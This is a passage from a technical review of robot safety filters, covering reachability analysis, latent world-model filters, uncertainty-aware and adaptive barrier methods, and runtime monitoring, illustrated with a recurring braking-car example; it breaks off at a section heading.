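The follow-up paper *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) replaced the grid with a DeepReach network that takes the time of day and cloud cover as extra inputs. Clouds and the aircraft's evening shadow barely changed the tube. TaxiNet averages neighbouring pixels before processing an image, which removes much of the difference between clear and overcast skies. Training a single value network for all five runways was unstable, so a separate network was used for each runway.

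The 2022 study also covered a wheeled robot that navigates indoors by camera. From some states the robot drove into a particular wall, and recolouring that wall to match another one corrected the network's output.

These tubes cover only the conditions that someone rendered. A robot also can't simply look up its position in the tube while running, because its position estimate comes from the network under suspicion. (The 2024 study trains a separate failure detector on the images for this purpose.)

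### Reachability inside a learned model

For some failures, such as spilling a bag of sweets, there is no convenient list of state variables to put on a grid. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* describes a *latent safety filter*, which learns the state, the dynamics and the failure set from images:

1. Record images and actions from many runs, including some failures, and label the images that show a failure.
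2. Train an *encoder*, a network that compresses the images into a list of numbers called the *latent state*, z.
3. Train a *world model*, which predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action.
4. Train a classifier ℓ(z) that is positive for safe latent states and negative for failures. It takes the place of the distance to the failure set.
5. Solve the discounted safety Bellman equation with ℓ(z) as the margin, by reinforcement learning on runs that the world model generates. This produces a value function and a safety policy.

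While the robot runs, the filter predicts the latent state that the task policy's next action would lead to. If that state's value is below a small threshold, the safety policy takes over.

In a simulated car problem with a known exact solution, the learned safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 safe starts, compared with 246 for a reinforcement-learning policy with access to the true state. In a harder simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The filter cut the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. In one example, the value function turned negative when the blocks began to tip, 14 steps before the classifier detected a fall.

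The hardware test used an open bag of Skittles and a deliberately poor task policy, trained on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed so that nothing fell out. This policy spilled Skittles from the open bag in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and three of those spills were a single Skittle each. A good policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not obstruct it.

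These are real improvements, but 4 failures in 15 is far above the failure rates that the certificates in earlier sections are meant to certify. Even a perfect solution of the Bellman equation would guarantee safety only within the learned model.

### Safe and unsafe states with the same latent state

A filter has to treat two situations alike if the encoder gives them the same latent state. Sometimes the images lack the information needed to tell the situations apart. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. A filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. A filter with colour and infrared cameras did so in all 20 trials, while one with only a colour camera failed in 85% of trials.

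Ordinary accuracy overstated how well overheating could be detected from the colour images. A classifier using the encoded colour images was right 87% of the time, but only 63% when the safe and overheated groups counted equally. Kim and colleagues estimated that the colour images removed 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, while the infrared images removed 80%.

In other tasks, a failure becomes visible only once it has happened. Kim and colleagues had the arm tilt an opaque bottle filled with rice. The colour-only world model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that then caused a spill. Adding a touch sensor to the gripper reduced this to one sequence. An extra sensor that is available only during training can still help the encoder learn to pick up subtler visual signs. Kim and colleagues found that this training and a more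 cautious threshold both improved safety but made the robot more conservative.

An encoder can also discard information that the images do contain. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) groups similar recorded latent states and actions into cells and measures this effect by the *overlap*, the share of safe examples whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe examples to avoid accepting any unsafe ones.

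Suppose the recorded safe states of the braking car at 12 m/s are spread evenly from 12 to 52 m from the wall, and the encoder gives every distance between 10 and 20 m the same latent state. Rejecting the unsafe states between 10 and 12 m then means also rejecting the safe states between 12 and 20 m. These make up 8 of the 40 m of safe states, an overlap of 20%.

Mootz and colleagues tested three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid the walls and a block that only the camera could detect. They set each filter's threshold so that the filter accepted about 2% of hazardous actions.

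| Source of the latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's encoder | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model's encoder, trained with safety labels as well | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate encoder, trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

All three filters met the 2% target on average, but the first accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. Its encoder had kept almost no information about the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the first filter always classified both scenes the same way. The filter with the separate encoder classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs.

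Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of reachable goals, but 48% of its episodes ended in contact. That fell to 7% with the separate encoder, slightly more than with the two filters that stopped the ball more often.

The overlap is more useful for ranking encoders than as an absolute figure because it depends on cell size. Doubling the number of cells lowered the separate encoder's overlap from about 45% to 37%. The overlap also counts only recorded examples, so it can't show whether the encoder will leave out a new kind of obstacle. The 2% target applies to the random actions in the recorded data, but the planner proposes different ones. All the results come from a single maze.

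### Safe predictions where there are no data

Even with a good encoder, a world model can predict a harmless outcome for an action that is absent from the training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car that must avoid two regions. The training data never showed the car entering one of them. When the world model simulated the car driving into that region, the next predicted image showed the car in a safe position elsewhere. A value function trained on these predictions learns to treat the region as harmless.

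A filter can overlook hazards that are missing from its training data, but it can also be too cautious if the data lacks the actions needed to escape a hazard. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance*, a world model trained on a car that only went straight or turned left led to a filter that classified states as unsafe if avoiding the obstacle required a right turn.

The same researchers replayed an unsafe lifting motion with new bags. The filter, trained only on red Skittles bags, still prevented spills with green and purple ones and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. This is probably because the encoder, which builds on a large pretrained vision network, handles new colours well, but the world model had learned how only one kind of bag moves. The filter can therefore fail on an object that looks familiar if it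 moves differently from the training bags.

### A value function trained on another policy's behaviour

The filters described so far switch abruptly to the safety policy, which can stop the robot from finishing its task. A latent barrier function allows smaller corrections. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, learn a safety Q-function and, apart from a small offset, accept an action u if

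Q(z, u) ≥ αV(z),

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.85, the value may fall by at most 15% in one step. The filter samples thousands of actions and picks the acceptable one closest to what the task policy proposed.

This requires accurate Q-values for actions that the task policy might take. But standard training collects data by running the safety policy, which may never grasp the bag. The value function must then estimate values for lifting and dragging motions that hardly occur in its training data. This mismatch exists even if the robot's surroundings never change.

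Nakamura and colleagues address this by drawing half the training runs from the safety policy and half from a task policy. They tested the method with an arm that held a Skittles bag by the closed end and tried to lift it. When the value function was trained without task-policy runs, the arm moved erratically and spilled Skittles in 20% of trials. With the mixed data, it spilled less often and slid the bag along the table instead of lifting it.

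They also made the classifier's output change gradually between safe and failed examples. An ordinary classifier gives nearly the same positive score to every state short of failure. For the braking car at 12 m/s, the resulting value would be almost the same at 13 m from the wall as at 100 m, so the filter could not distinguish the actions that reduce the margin until just before failure.

In 60 trials with a learned task policy, the robot without a filter spilled sweets in 62% and lifted the bag safely in the other 38%. A switching filter prevented every spill, but the robot often stalled, so the success rate stayed at 38%. The barrier filter also prevented every spill and raised success to 80%. Without the smoother classifier, success fell back to 38%, so this comparison is better evidence for the smoothing than for the mixed data. The mixed data also come from a task policy that stays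 fixed during training, so the mismatch can return if someone later retrains or replaces that policy.

### Treating the edge of the data as a failure set

One response to these gaps is to keep the robot where it has data. A density model, which estimates how common a state and action are in the training data, can reject unfamiliar actions one at a time. But a familiar action can still lead to a state from which every option is unfamiliar. *Lyapunov Density Models*, by Kang and colleagues (2022), addresses this by looking ahead in the same way as reachability analysis. If p(x, u) is the data density and x′ the next state, the method computes, leaving out a discount factor,

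G(x, u) = min{ p(x, u), max over u′ of G(x′, u′) }.

G is the lowest training data density the robot will encounter from now on if it acts to keep that minimum as high as possible. It satisfies the safety Bellman equation, with density in place of distance from failure. Given an accurate model, a controller that takes only actions with G above a chosen level can stay above that level indefinitely.

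Suppose the braking car's training data come from drivers who always left at least 2 m to spare on a dry road. At 12 m/s, the data then include no positions closer than 14 m to the wall. Keeping G high makes the car brake in time, even though no one has labelled a crash. But if some of the drivers had crashed often, crashes would be common in the data too, so density alone does not measure safety.

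Seo and colleagues combine the two criteria in a filter called UNISafe. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and use their disagreement, σ, as a measure of the world model's uncertainty. The margin becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ(c − σ) },

where c is a threshold and κ a scaling factor. It is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the networks disagree too much. Solving the reachability problem with this margin yields a safety policy that steers away from both.

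The uncertainty has to depend on the action as well as the latent state, because a wrong prediction can land on a familiar latent state, as with the car's predicted jump to safety. Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated car whose training data contained no failures. A filter based on disagreement recognised 95% of the unsafe states, compared with 56% for one based only on the density of latent states.

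In a simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Over 1,000 starts, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent safety filter and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe overrode the task policy on 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter, and left 8% of runs unfinished. A version of UNISafe that did not separate disagreement from ordinary randomness failed slightly less often (18%) but left 28% of runs unfinished.

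Seo and colleagues choose the threshold c by conformal prediction from runs similar to the training data. This limits how often the filter raises false alarms in familiar conditions, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones, because the calibration data contain none. In the simulated-car test, raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states recognised from 95% to 43%.

### Whether the uncertainty estimate survives the shift

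An ensemble detects a problem only if its members disagree, and networks trained on the same data can all make the same error. If every member learned braking on dry roads, they all overestimate how well the brakes work on a wet road that looks dry in the camera image, and they barely disagree.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested a simulated car on a slippery patch, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The UNISafe filter's uncertainty score was no higher inside the patch than outside, and the car hit an obstacle. Another filter, ACoFi, adjusts its threshold by comparing the value function with its training target. This comparison also failed, because both quantities came from the same wrong world model.

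Uncertainty estimates can get worse over long predictions. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested a widely used type of world model on four simulated control tasks. When the model started from unfamiliar states, its predictions tended to drift back towards well-known latent states. The ensemble's uncertainty then fell, although the predicted motion still differed from the true motion. A model that used joint positions and speeds instead of images became unstable and visibly uncertain, which is more useful. Disagreement within the ensemble was still a good guide to the latent model's single-step uncertainty, so the problem is mainly in judging a whole predicted run. The paper describes its evidence for the drift itself as qualitative.

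Cao and Bansal use a more direct signal, the world model's prediction error. At each step, their filter compares the latent state the world model predicted with the one the encoder computes from the new image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, up to a fixed maximum, and takes the lowest safety value it can find within that radius. When the predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter interferes little.

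The filters were tested on a real arm that replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the tomato was jerked out suddenly, both the new filter and UNISafe prevented many of the failures, probably because the unusual action made UNISafe's ensemble disagree. When the images arrived ten steps (two-thirds of a second) late, the best of the older filters prevented only half as many failures as the new one. Delayed images still resemble the training images, so the ensemble was unlikely to disagree. In a simulated shelf task with similar shifts, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled.

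The formal guarantee for the new filter is loose. With the settings from the simulated task, it allows the error to exceed the radius on up to 47% of the steps in a 100-step run. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter changes the robot's actions.

Prediction error also reveals a shift only after the robot does something that the shift affects. While the braking car coasts or brakes gently, it moves the same way on a wet road as on a dry one. If a filter that assumes a dry road first brakes hard 12 m from the wall, at 12 m/s, the error appears when the car already needs 18 m to stop on the wet road.

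## Redrawing the boundary while the robot operates

If the filter in the last example had accounted for the wet road, it would have braked the car 18 m from the wall instead of 12 m. Solving the reachability problem again would produce the new boundary, but this usually takes longer than the fraction of a second available. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) notes that neither exact nor learned value functions adapt easily when the dynamics change after deployment. The robot's other options depend on what has changed.

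### Making the changed quantity an input

If the designer knows in advance which quantity may change, the value function can take it as an input. Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, compute a whole family of safe regions before deployment, and the robot looks up the one that matches current conditions. For the braking car, the family is

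V(d, v, a) = d − v²/(2a),

with the available deceleration a as a third input. At 12 m/s, 15 m from the wall, the margin is +3 m for a = 6 m/s², +0.6 m for 5 and −3 m for 4. To compute such a family, one treats a as an extra state variable that never changes. Each parameter therefore adds a dimension to the problem, which quickly rules out a grid.

*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) applies the idea to a vehicle on a track, with friction, the size of disturbances and the shape of the track as inputs. The method holds these inputs constant over each predicted run, so the value for a dry road is the margin if the road stays dry. Suppose the car is 13 m from the wall at 12 m/s, and the last 5 m are wet. The dry-road value is +1 m, but the car hits the wall at almost 3 m/s even under full braking.

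*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) uses the robot's confidence in its model of a nearby person as the input, rather than a physical property of the robot. When the person stops behaving as predicted, the robot enlarges its estimate of the region the person might reach.

### Working with a range of values

A robot seldom knows the parameter exactly. Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, have it keep a range of plausible values and assume the worst of them. They first train a safety policy in simulation that takes the parameter as an input. At each step, the robot then does the following:

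1. Simulate the safety policy from the present state under each plausible value, and record the smallest clearance.
2. If the lowest of these clearances is above a threshold, let the task policy act. Otherwise, use the safety policy.
3. Update the range from the motion that follows.

If the car's braking deceleration could be anywhere from 4 to 6 m/s², its boundary at 12 m/s is 18 m from the wall. Once measurements narrow the range to 5.5 to 6 m/s², the boundary moves to 13.1 m. Shih and colleagues prove that the calculation never overstates the margin over the simulated horizon if the true value is one of those simulated. For a continuous range, they simulate closely spaced values, so the guarantee no longer holds.

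The simulated tests used robots whose mass differed from the assumed one. From difficult starts near an obstacle, a two-link arm avoided it in 99.5% of trials with the method, compared with 85% when the filter kept using the wrong mass. For a three-link arm, the rates were 39.5% and 27.5%. Both methods did much better on the three-link arm when damping made its motion easier to learn, which suggests that its safety policy fails even when given the correct mass, a problem that a better mass estimate cannot fix.

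Recomputing the margin took 0.1 to 0.25 seconds per step for these systems. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) move nearly all of that work to the design stage. Their delivery robot must stay within 1 m of a planned path, and the changing parameter is the path's curvature. They divide the possible curvatures into narrow bins. For each bin, they compute the region of states from which a backup controller brings the robot back to the path. While driving, the robot finds the bins that the path ahead passes through and uses the intersection of their regions, which is at least as large as the intersection over all the bins. The module that decides when to switch controllers adds 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case.

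Jäger and colleagues state that the intersection also covers a change of bin during a recovery, but each proof covers only runs that stay within one bin. A state can be recoverable on a steady left-hand bend and on a steady right-hand bend, but not when the road changes from one to the other during the recovery.

### Keeping a bank of plausible models

Some changes are too abrupt for an estimate that moves gradually. A gust can reverse within a single time step, and a robot can drop its load. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, give the robot a large fixed collection of candidate models and let recent motion determine which ones count:

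1. Each model predicts the robot's latest movement from the previous state and action.
2. The filter adds up each model's squared errors over a short window.
3. It keeps every model whose total is within a set tolerance of the lowest.
4. It picks the action closest to the task policy's choice that satisfies the barrier condition for all the models it has kept.

Suppose the car's bank contains models of icy, wet and dry roads, with maximum decelerations of 2, 4 and 6 m/s², and the road is dry. While the car coasts at 12 m/s, all three models predict the same motion, so the filter keeps them all and places the boundary 36 m from the wall, as the ice model requires. Braking at 3 m/s² rules out ice and moves the boundary to 18 m. The car must brake harder than 4 m/s² to rule out the wet road and move the boundary to 12 m. With a tolerance of zero, the filter keeps only one model, chosen arbitrarily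 when several fit equally well.

In simulation, a quadrotor carrying an unknown load equal to 30% of its mass had to descend through five gates while the crosswind reversed three times. With a bank of 11,341 models and a window of a tenth of a second, it arrived safely from all 26 starting points. The best of three other adaptive filters succeeded from 88% of them. With a filter built for the worst case, the quadrotor never hit anything, but it flew out of the arena and never reached the goal. The comparison somewhat favours the bank because the load was one of its parameters, while the other adaptive filters could represent only an added force.

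In hardware tests, AL-Sunni and colleagues used up to 250,000 models. A fan pushed a small quadrotor towards an obstacle as it flew past, and the quadrotor stayed outside the forbidden zone in all eight flights. With a single fixed model, it entered the zone in six of eight flights. A miniature racing car on slippery plastic tyres completed six laps, but it crashed when the same controller used a fixed model.

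The safety proof requires the bank to contain a model at least as pessimistic as reality, the tolerance to be wide enough to keep that model, and some action to satisfy every model kept. The robot cannot determine how wide the tolerance must be, so AL-Sunni and colleagues choose it by experiment. In simulation, raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.05 increased the typical closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 cm. All the hardware tests used a tolerance of zero, so their safety depended on the best-fitting model also being pessimistic enough.

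### Building a region from a sensor map

A new obstacle changes the failure set, which can take far too many shapes to describe with a short list of parameters. Derajić and colleagues therefore feed the robot's local map into a large network that outputs the weights of a much smaller one. The large network runs once per map, and the filter can then query the small one 200 times a second for the value at any state near the robot. They trained on exact grid solutions for 16,000 to 20,000 maps.

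The small network predicts only the difference between the present clearance and the value function:

V(x) = g(x) − r(x), with r(x) ≥ 0.

For the braking car, r is the stopping distance. As in ConDR, V can never exceed the clearance, so the predicted safe region cannot overlap an obstacle on the map, but it can still contain states from which a crash is unavoidable. For example, if the network outputs 10 m for a car at 12 m/s on a dry road, the region extends 2 m too close to the wall.

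In hardware trials with random obstacles, a ground robot succeeded in all ten runs with the new method and in seven with the best older planner. A version that predicted V directly, without the constraint on r, also succeeded in all ten, so the trials support learning from maps but don't show that the constraint helps.

The robot must also be outside the new unsafe region when an updated map reveals it. In simulation, Derajić and colleagues' quadcopter flew at up to 2 m/s along each axis and could brake at 1 m/s², so it needed 2 m to stop. Its map extended 3 m in each direction and updated every 0.2 s, in which time the quadcopter could travel 0.4 m. An obstacle directly ahead would appear on the map at least 2.6 m away, which leaves 0.6 m to spare before allowing for the quadcopter's size. The calculation doesn't cover an obstacle that was hidden behind another one.

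### Giving the new failure set as an image

People may also change their minds about what counts as a failure. The latent safety filters in the previous section learn one failure set from labelled images and keep it. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply an image of the outcome to avoid, such as sweets lying on a particular part of a table. The filter encodes the image as a latent state z_c and treats any latent state z too similar to z_c as a failure.

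The value function then has two inputs, V(z, z_c). During training, the program repeatedly picks a random image from the world model's data and treats it as the forbidden outcome, so the network learns to avoid many different outcomes.

Similarity between raw latent states does not closely follow the features that matter for safety, such as an object's position, so Agrawal and colleagues added a small network, trained on labelled positions, to extract those features. For a simulated car, this raised the accuracy of telling safe states from unsafe ones from 75.5% to 94.2%, with both classes weighted equally. From 250 safe starts, the safety policy avoided the forbidden area in 92.4% of runs, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained on one fixed area. Allowing the forbidden area to change therefore reduced performance little, if at all, although both filters failed from roughly one safe start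 in twelve.

AnySafe compared its filter with three fixed ones on a real arm that swept chocolates across a table. Each fixed filter was trained for a different area. Given an image of an area between two of these, the AnySafe filter detected that the arm was about to push the chocolates into it, but none of the fixed filters did.

The designers set the similarity threshold using conformal prediction. On the arm, they chose it to recognise at least 90% of the image pairs that people had labelled as similar. This guarantee covers the similarity measure but not the learned value function. Agrawal and colleagues also limit their claim to images that the world model saw during training, so a user who can forbid a new place for the chocolates may not be able to forbid a kind of accident missing from those images.

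### Repairing a certificate around a new obstacle

Learned regions adapt quickly but carry no proof. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, start from a policy with a proven barrier function and restore the proof when an obstacle appears. They change only what lies near it:

1. Draw a box around the obstacle with some room on every side. Outside the box, keep the old policy and barrier function.
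2. Inside the box, reuse an existing barrier network but recompute the weights of its last layer. With the policy fixed, the barrier conditions are linear in these weights, so a linear program can search for them.
3. If no weights work, adjust the policy inside the box as well, and solve the linear program again after each adjustment.
4. If that fails too, train a new policy and barrier function for the box alone.
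5. Check that the old and new functions fit together where the robot crosses the edge of the box.

The last step is necessary because the robot can cross from one side to the other unsafely even if each function is valid on its own side. Reachability analysis finds the states in which the robot can enter or leave the box. Lv and colleagues give unsafe states positive barrier values, the opposite sign from earlier sections. The new function's highest value just after entry, suitably scaled, must be no more than a fixed fraction of the old function's lowest value just before entry. A similar condition applies to leaving the box.

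The table gives the time in seconds for the first three of five obstacles. B1 and B2 are standard benchmark problems.

| Problem | Full retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, second obstacle | Repair, third obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 | 68 | 14 | 14 |
| B2 | 1,310 | 50 | 54 | 11 |
| Mountain car | 1,114 | 322 | 29 | 29 |
| Pendulum | Failed | 932 | 83 | 86 |

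Repair succeeded for all five obstacles on all four problems. Full retraining, limited to two hours, succeeded only for the first obstacle on three of the problems. Lv and colleagues report that repair was 17.3 times faster on average, but this average covers only the three cases where retraining worked, with speedups ranging from 3.5 to 26 times. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% below that of the original policy.

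Later repairs are faster because they start from the previous repaired function, which already describes a box with an obstacle in it. Shrinking the box's default margin around the obstacle by 40% made repair fail on both problems shown, while enlarging it by 40% made local retraining necessary. Repair may fail in a small box because the robot has too little room to avoid the obstacle. For example, if the braking car enters at 12 m/s with only 5 m left before the obstacle, no policy inside the box can stop it in time.

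The linear program checks the conditions at grid points, with a margin to cover the gaps between them, so grid size would again be a problem in larger state spaces. The repair times exclude the time the robot takes to detect the obstacle. A car at 12 m/s travels 168 m in 14 seconds, so something else has to keep the robot safe until the repair is complete. The method is best suited to a machine that passes the same new obstacle many times and can wait for the first repair, such as a vehicle in a mine.

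### Shrinking a margin with e-values

Sometimes the designer knows that the model is wrong but not by how much. A filter can subtract a margin c from its predicted barrier value at each step, but a large c slows the robot and a small one may not cover the error. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) starts with a large margin and reduces it as evidence accumulates.

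After each step, the robot calculates how far the barrier value fell below the predicted value. For the braking car, the barrier value is the distance that would remain after stopping. Under full braking at 12 m/s, the dry-road model predicts no change in this value over a tenth of a second, but on a wet road it falls by about 0.4 m. A margin of 0.4 m per step is enough to cover this error, unlike a margin of 0.1 m.

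To test a smaller margin, the robot starts by supposing that the error exceeds it with probability at least 10% at every step. It keeps a running number, the *e-value*, which begins at 1. Each step without an exceedance multiplies it by 1.05, and each exceedance multiplies it by 0.55. If the true probability is exactly 10%, the average factor is

0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1,

and if it is higher, the average is below 1. The e-value therefore has no tendency to grow while the supposition is true, and the probability that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. After 62 steps without an exceedance it is 1.05⁶², or about 20.6, so the robot can certify the margin with at most a 5% chance of having done so falsely. One exceedance along the way raises the requirement to 74 clean steps.

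The robot may check the e-value after every step, and the steps need not be independent. This matters because the margin affects the robot's actions and therefore its later errors. The factors are adjustable. Multiplying by 1.11 for each clean step would take only 29 steps, but a single exceedance would then permanently reduce the e-value to zero. Trakas and colleagues average several choices of factors.

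However, the robot has certified only that the risk was below 10% at *some* moment during the test. If the car collects 62 clean steps on dry roads and then drives into rain, the risk of exceeding a 0.1 m margin can jump from 0 to 100% in one step. The filter therefore needs a bound on how much the risk can have risen since the test, based on how far the state and action have moved and how fast the disturbances can change. It uses a certified margin only while the tested rate plus this possible increase stays below the designer's limit. Because certificates expire, the robot keeps starting new tests.

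The method also needs a margin that is safe before any evidence exists and that it can return to when no certificate applies. Trakas and colleagues assume that the designer knows a margin that always covers the error and leaves a permissible action. The method can thus recover speed lost to a known worst-case bound, but it can't replace that bound.

In a simulated maze, they tested for a rate of 25% and set the limit at 30%. With the sharpest estimate of how fast risk could rise, the margin averaged 52% of the fallback, and the average journey took 51.3 seconds instead of 54.4. With a cruder estimate, the margin averaged 97% of the fallback, and the robot saved almost no time. None of the 200 runs in either setting exceeded the 30% limit at any step, whereas two methods that control only the long-run average exceeded it in 65.5% and 99.5% of runs.

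A limit of 30% per step is still weak protection over a journey. The bound on the probability of leaving the safe set reaches 100% five steps after the earliest possible certificate. (Exceeding the margin at one step seldom means a collision, so the actual risk was far lower.)

*Neural Barriers* (2026) learns the model error itself while the robot operates in wind. Its filter became less conservative as data accumulated, and a warm start made the beginning of the run steadier.

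### Surviving until the new boundary is ready

A delayed update does little harm when it enlarges the safe region. Shih and colleagues' range and Trakas and colleagues' margin both start out conservative, so a delay only makes the robot move slowly for longer, provided that the initial assumption covered the true conditions. A delay is more dangerous when conditions worsen after the robot has relaxed its limits. AL-Sunni and colleagues point out that standard methods for narrowing a range assume the parameter is constant, so the range never widens again.

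Suppose the car's filter has correctly settled on the dry-road boundary, 12 m from the wall at 12 m/s, and the road then turns wet. If the wall is 15 m away, no update can help, because the car already needs 18 m to stop. AL-Sunni and colleagues exclude this case from their proof by assuming that a change never puts the robot in such a state by itself. If the wall is 20 m away, the car has a sixth of a second to recognise the change and start braking fully, so a calculation that takes a quarter of a second would finish too late. A model bank with a window of a tenth of a second might be fast enough, but only if the car is already braking hard enough to tell the two roads apart.

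The car can safely use the 12 m boundary only if it knows that the road will stay dry for the two seconds it takes to stop. Jäger and colleagues explicitly require their estimate of the parameter to hold for the longest possible recovery. Their robot can meet this requirement because the planned path shows the bends in advance. The car would need a camera or a report from another vehicle to forecast friction, since braking measures it only on the road already under the wheels.

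## Monitoring the boundary at runtime and acting on a warning

A robot that can't forecast a change can still watch for signs that it is close to the boundary of its safe region, that the assumptions behind that boundary no longer hold, or that its policy is about to fail. If it detects any of these, it can hand control to a safer controller.

These problems can occur separately, so a monitor designed for one can miss the other two. A car 13 m from the wall at 12 m/s on a dry road is close to the boundary, although its model is correct. On a wet road 100 m from the wall, the car is in no danger yet, but a filter designed for dry roads already has the wrong model. A policy that misclassifies the wall as open road is about to fail even if the brakes and the model are perfect.

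### Checking the next state

The robot is near the boundary when the value function V is close to zero. A monitor can therefore predict the state that the policy's next action would lead to, and warn if V is zero or less there. Suppose the car is 13 m from the wall and the policy proposes to hold 12 m/s for another tenth of a second. The car would then be 11.8 m away, with a margin of −0.2 m, so the monitor warns while full braking can still prevent the crash. A monitor that checked only the present state would compute a margin of +1 m and let the car continue. If V may be wrong, the threshold has to be above zero by one of the margins described in earlier sections.

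This check is only as reliable as the model and the sensors. On a wet road, V computed for a dry road can be positive when a crash is already unavoidable, and the error cannot be detected from V alone.

### Testing whether the assumptions still hold

A *prediction residual*, the difference between the motion the model predicts and the motion the robot measures, can show that the model is wrong, but a real change is hard to tell from noise. Suppose the car brakes fully and each accelerometer reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 m/s². The dry-road model predicts a deceleration of 6 m/s², but the car decelerates at only 4 m/s² on the wet road, so the typical residual is 2 m/s², the same size as the noise. Averaging nine independent readings cuts the noise to a third, which puts the typical residual three standard deviations from zero. At ten readings a second, this takes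 0.9 seconds, and the car travels more than 9 m in that time.

The threshold also has to allow for repeated checks. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied at 40 independent checkpoints, raises at least one false alarm in 87% of runs. Dividing the 5% by 40 keeps the total at 5% or below, but each check then needs stronger evidence, roughly the three standard deviations above. (The e-values in the previous section allow any number of checks.)

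Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, show how slow such a monitor can be. They studied text classifiers that sort written requests by intent and decline to answer when unsure. In one test, they turned a small share of confident, correct answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. A robot faces a similar problem on a wet road that looks dry. Their monitor tracked two signals at 40 checkpoints and had correct labels for 5% of the traffic. Within 2,000 probes, it caught only 11.3% of shifts that affected 2.5% of outcomes.

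Small samples make it hard for any monitor to detect a small rise in the error rate. Among 100 labelled answers, a rise of 2.5 percentage points adds two or three errors, which chance alone often does. Comparing the new inputs with the old ones can't help here, because their distribution is the same. Unlike a text classifier, a robot can measure the result of each movement at once, without waiting for someone to label it. But a monitor that counts rare events, such as dropped objects, still has the small-sample problem.

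Detecting a shift also does not restore the old performance. When the shift affected 5% of outcomes, recalibrating on new labels brought precision back to 91%, above the 90% target, but the classifier answered only about half of the requests. When it affected 10%, no threshold met the target, so the classifier declined every request.

### Predicting the rest of the run

Residuals describe motion that has already happened. *Predictive runtime verification* uses the run so far to predict the rest, and checks the prediction against a safety requirement. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, write the requirement in a formal language that can express rules such as "stay behind the line until the gate opens." Each run gets a score, which is positive if the run satisfies the rule and larger the more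 comfortably it does so. For the braking car, the score could be its smallest distance from the wall. The method has four steps:

1. Train a model on simulated runs to predict the robot's future motion.
2. On separate calibration runs, record by how much the predicted score exceeds the true one.
3. Choose a high quantile of these excesses, using robust conformal prediction to allow for a bounded shift between the simulator and the real robot.
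4. While the robot runs, subtract this quantile from the predicted score. If the result is positive, the run will satisfy the rule with at least the chosen probability.

Suppose the model predicts that the car will stop 4 m short of the wall. In calibration, it overestimated this gap by at most 2 m in 90% of runs and by at most 5 m in 95%. If the distribution has not shifted, the car will stop at least 2 m short with 90% probability, ignoring a small finite-sample correction. For a bound that still holds with 90% probability under a total variation shift of up to 0.05, the robot must use the 95% quantile of the error, which is 5 m, as in the section on sampling. The lower bound on the gap is then −1 m, and the robot should treat this as a warning.

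A second version of the method bounds each condition in the rule separately. This shows the operator which condition is at risk, but the bound is looser than in the first version. Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to groups of robots and test it on a simulated swarm of drones.

The designer must still supply the size of the shift, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge is often not known exactly in advance. A monitor built for a shift of 0.05 still reports 90% confidence when the true shift is 0.35. A quantile calibrated for one moment of the run is valid only for a check at that moment, so a robot that checks continuously needs a further allowance for the repeated checks.

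### Sentinel

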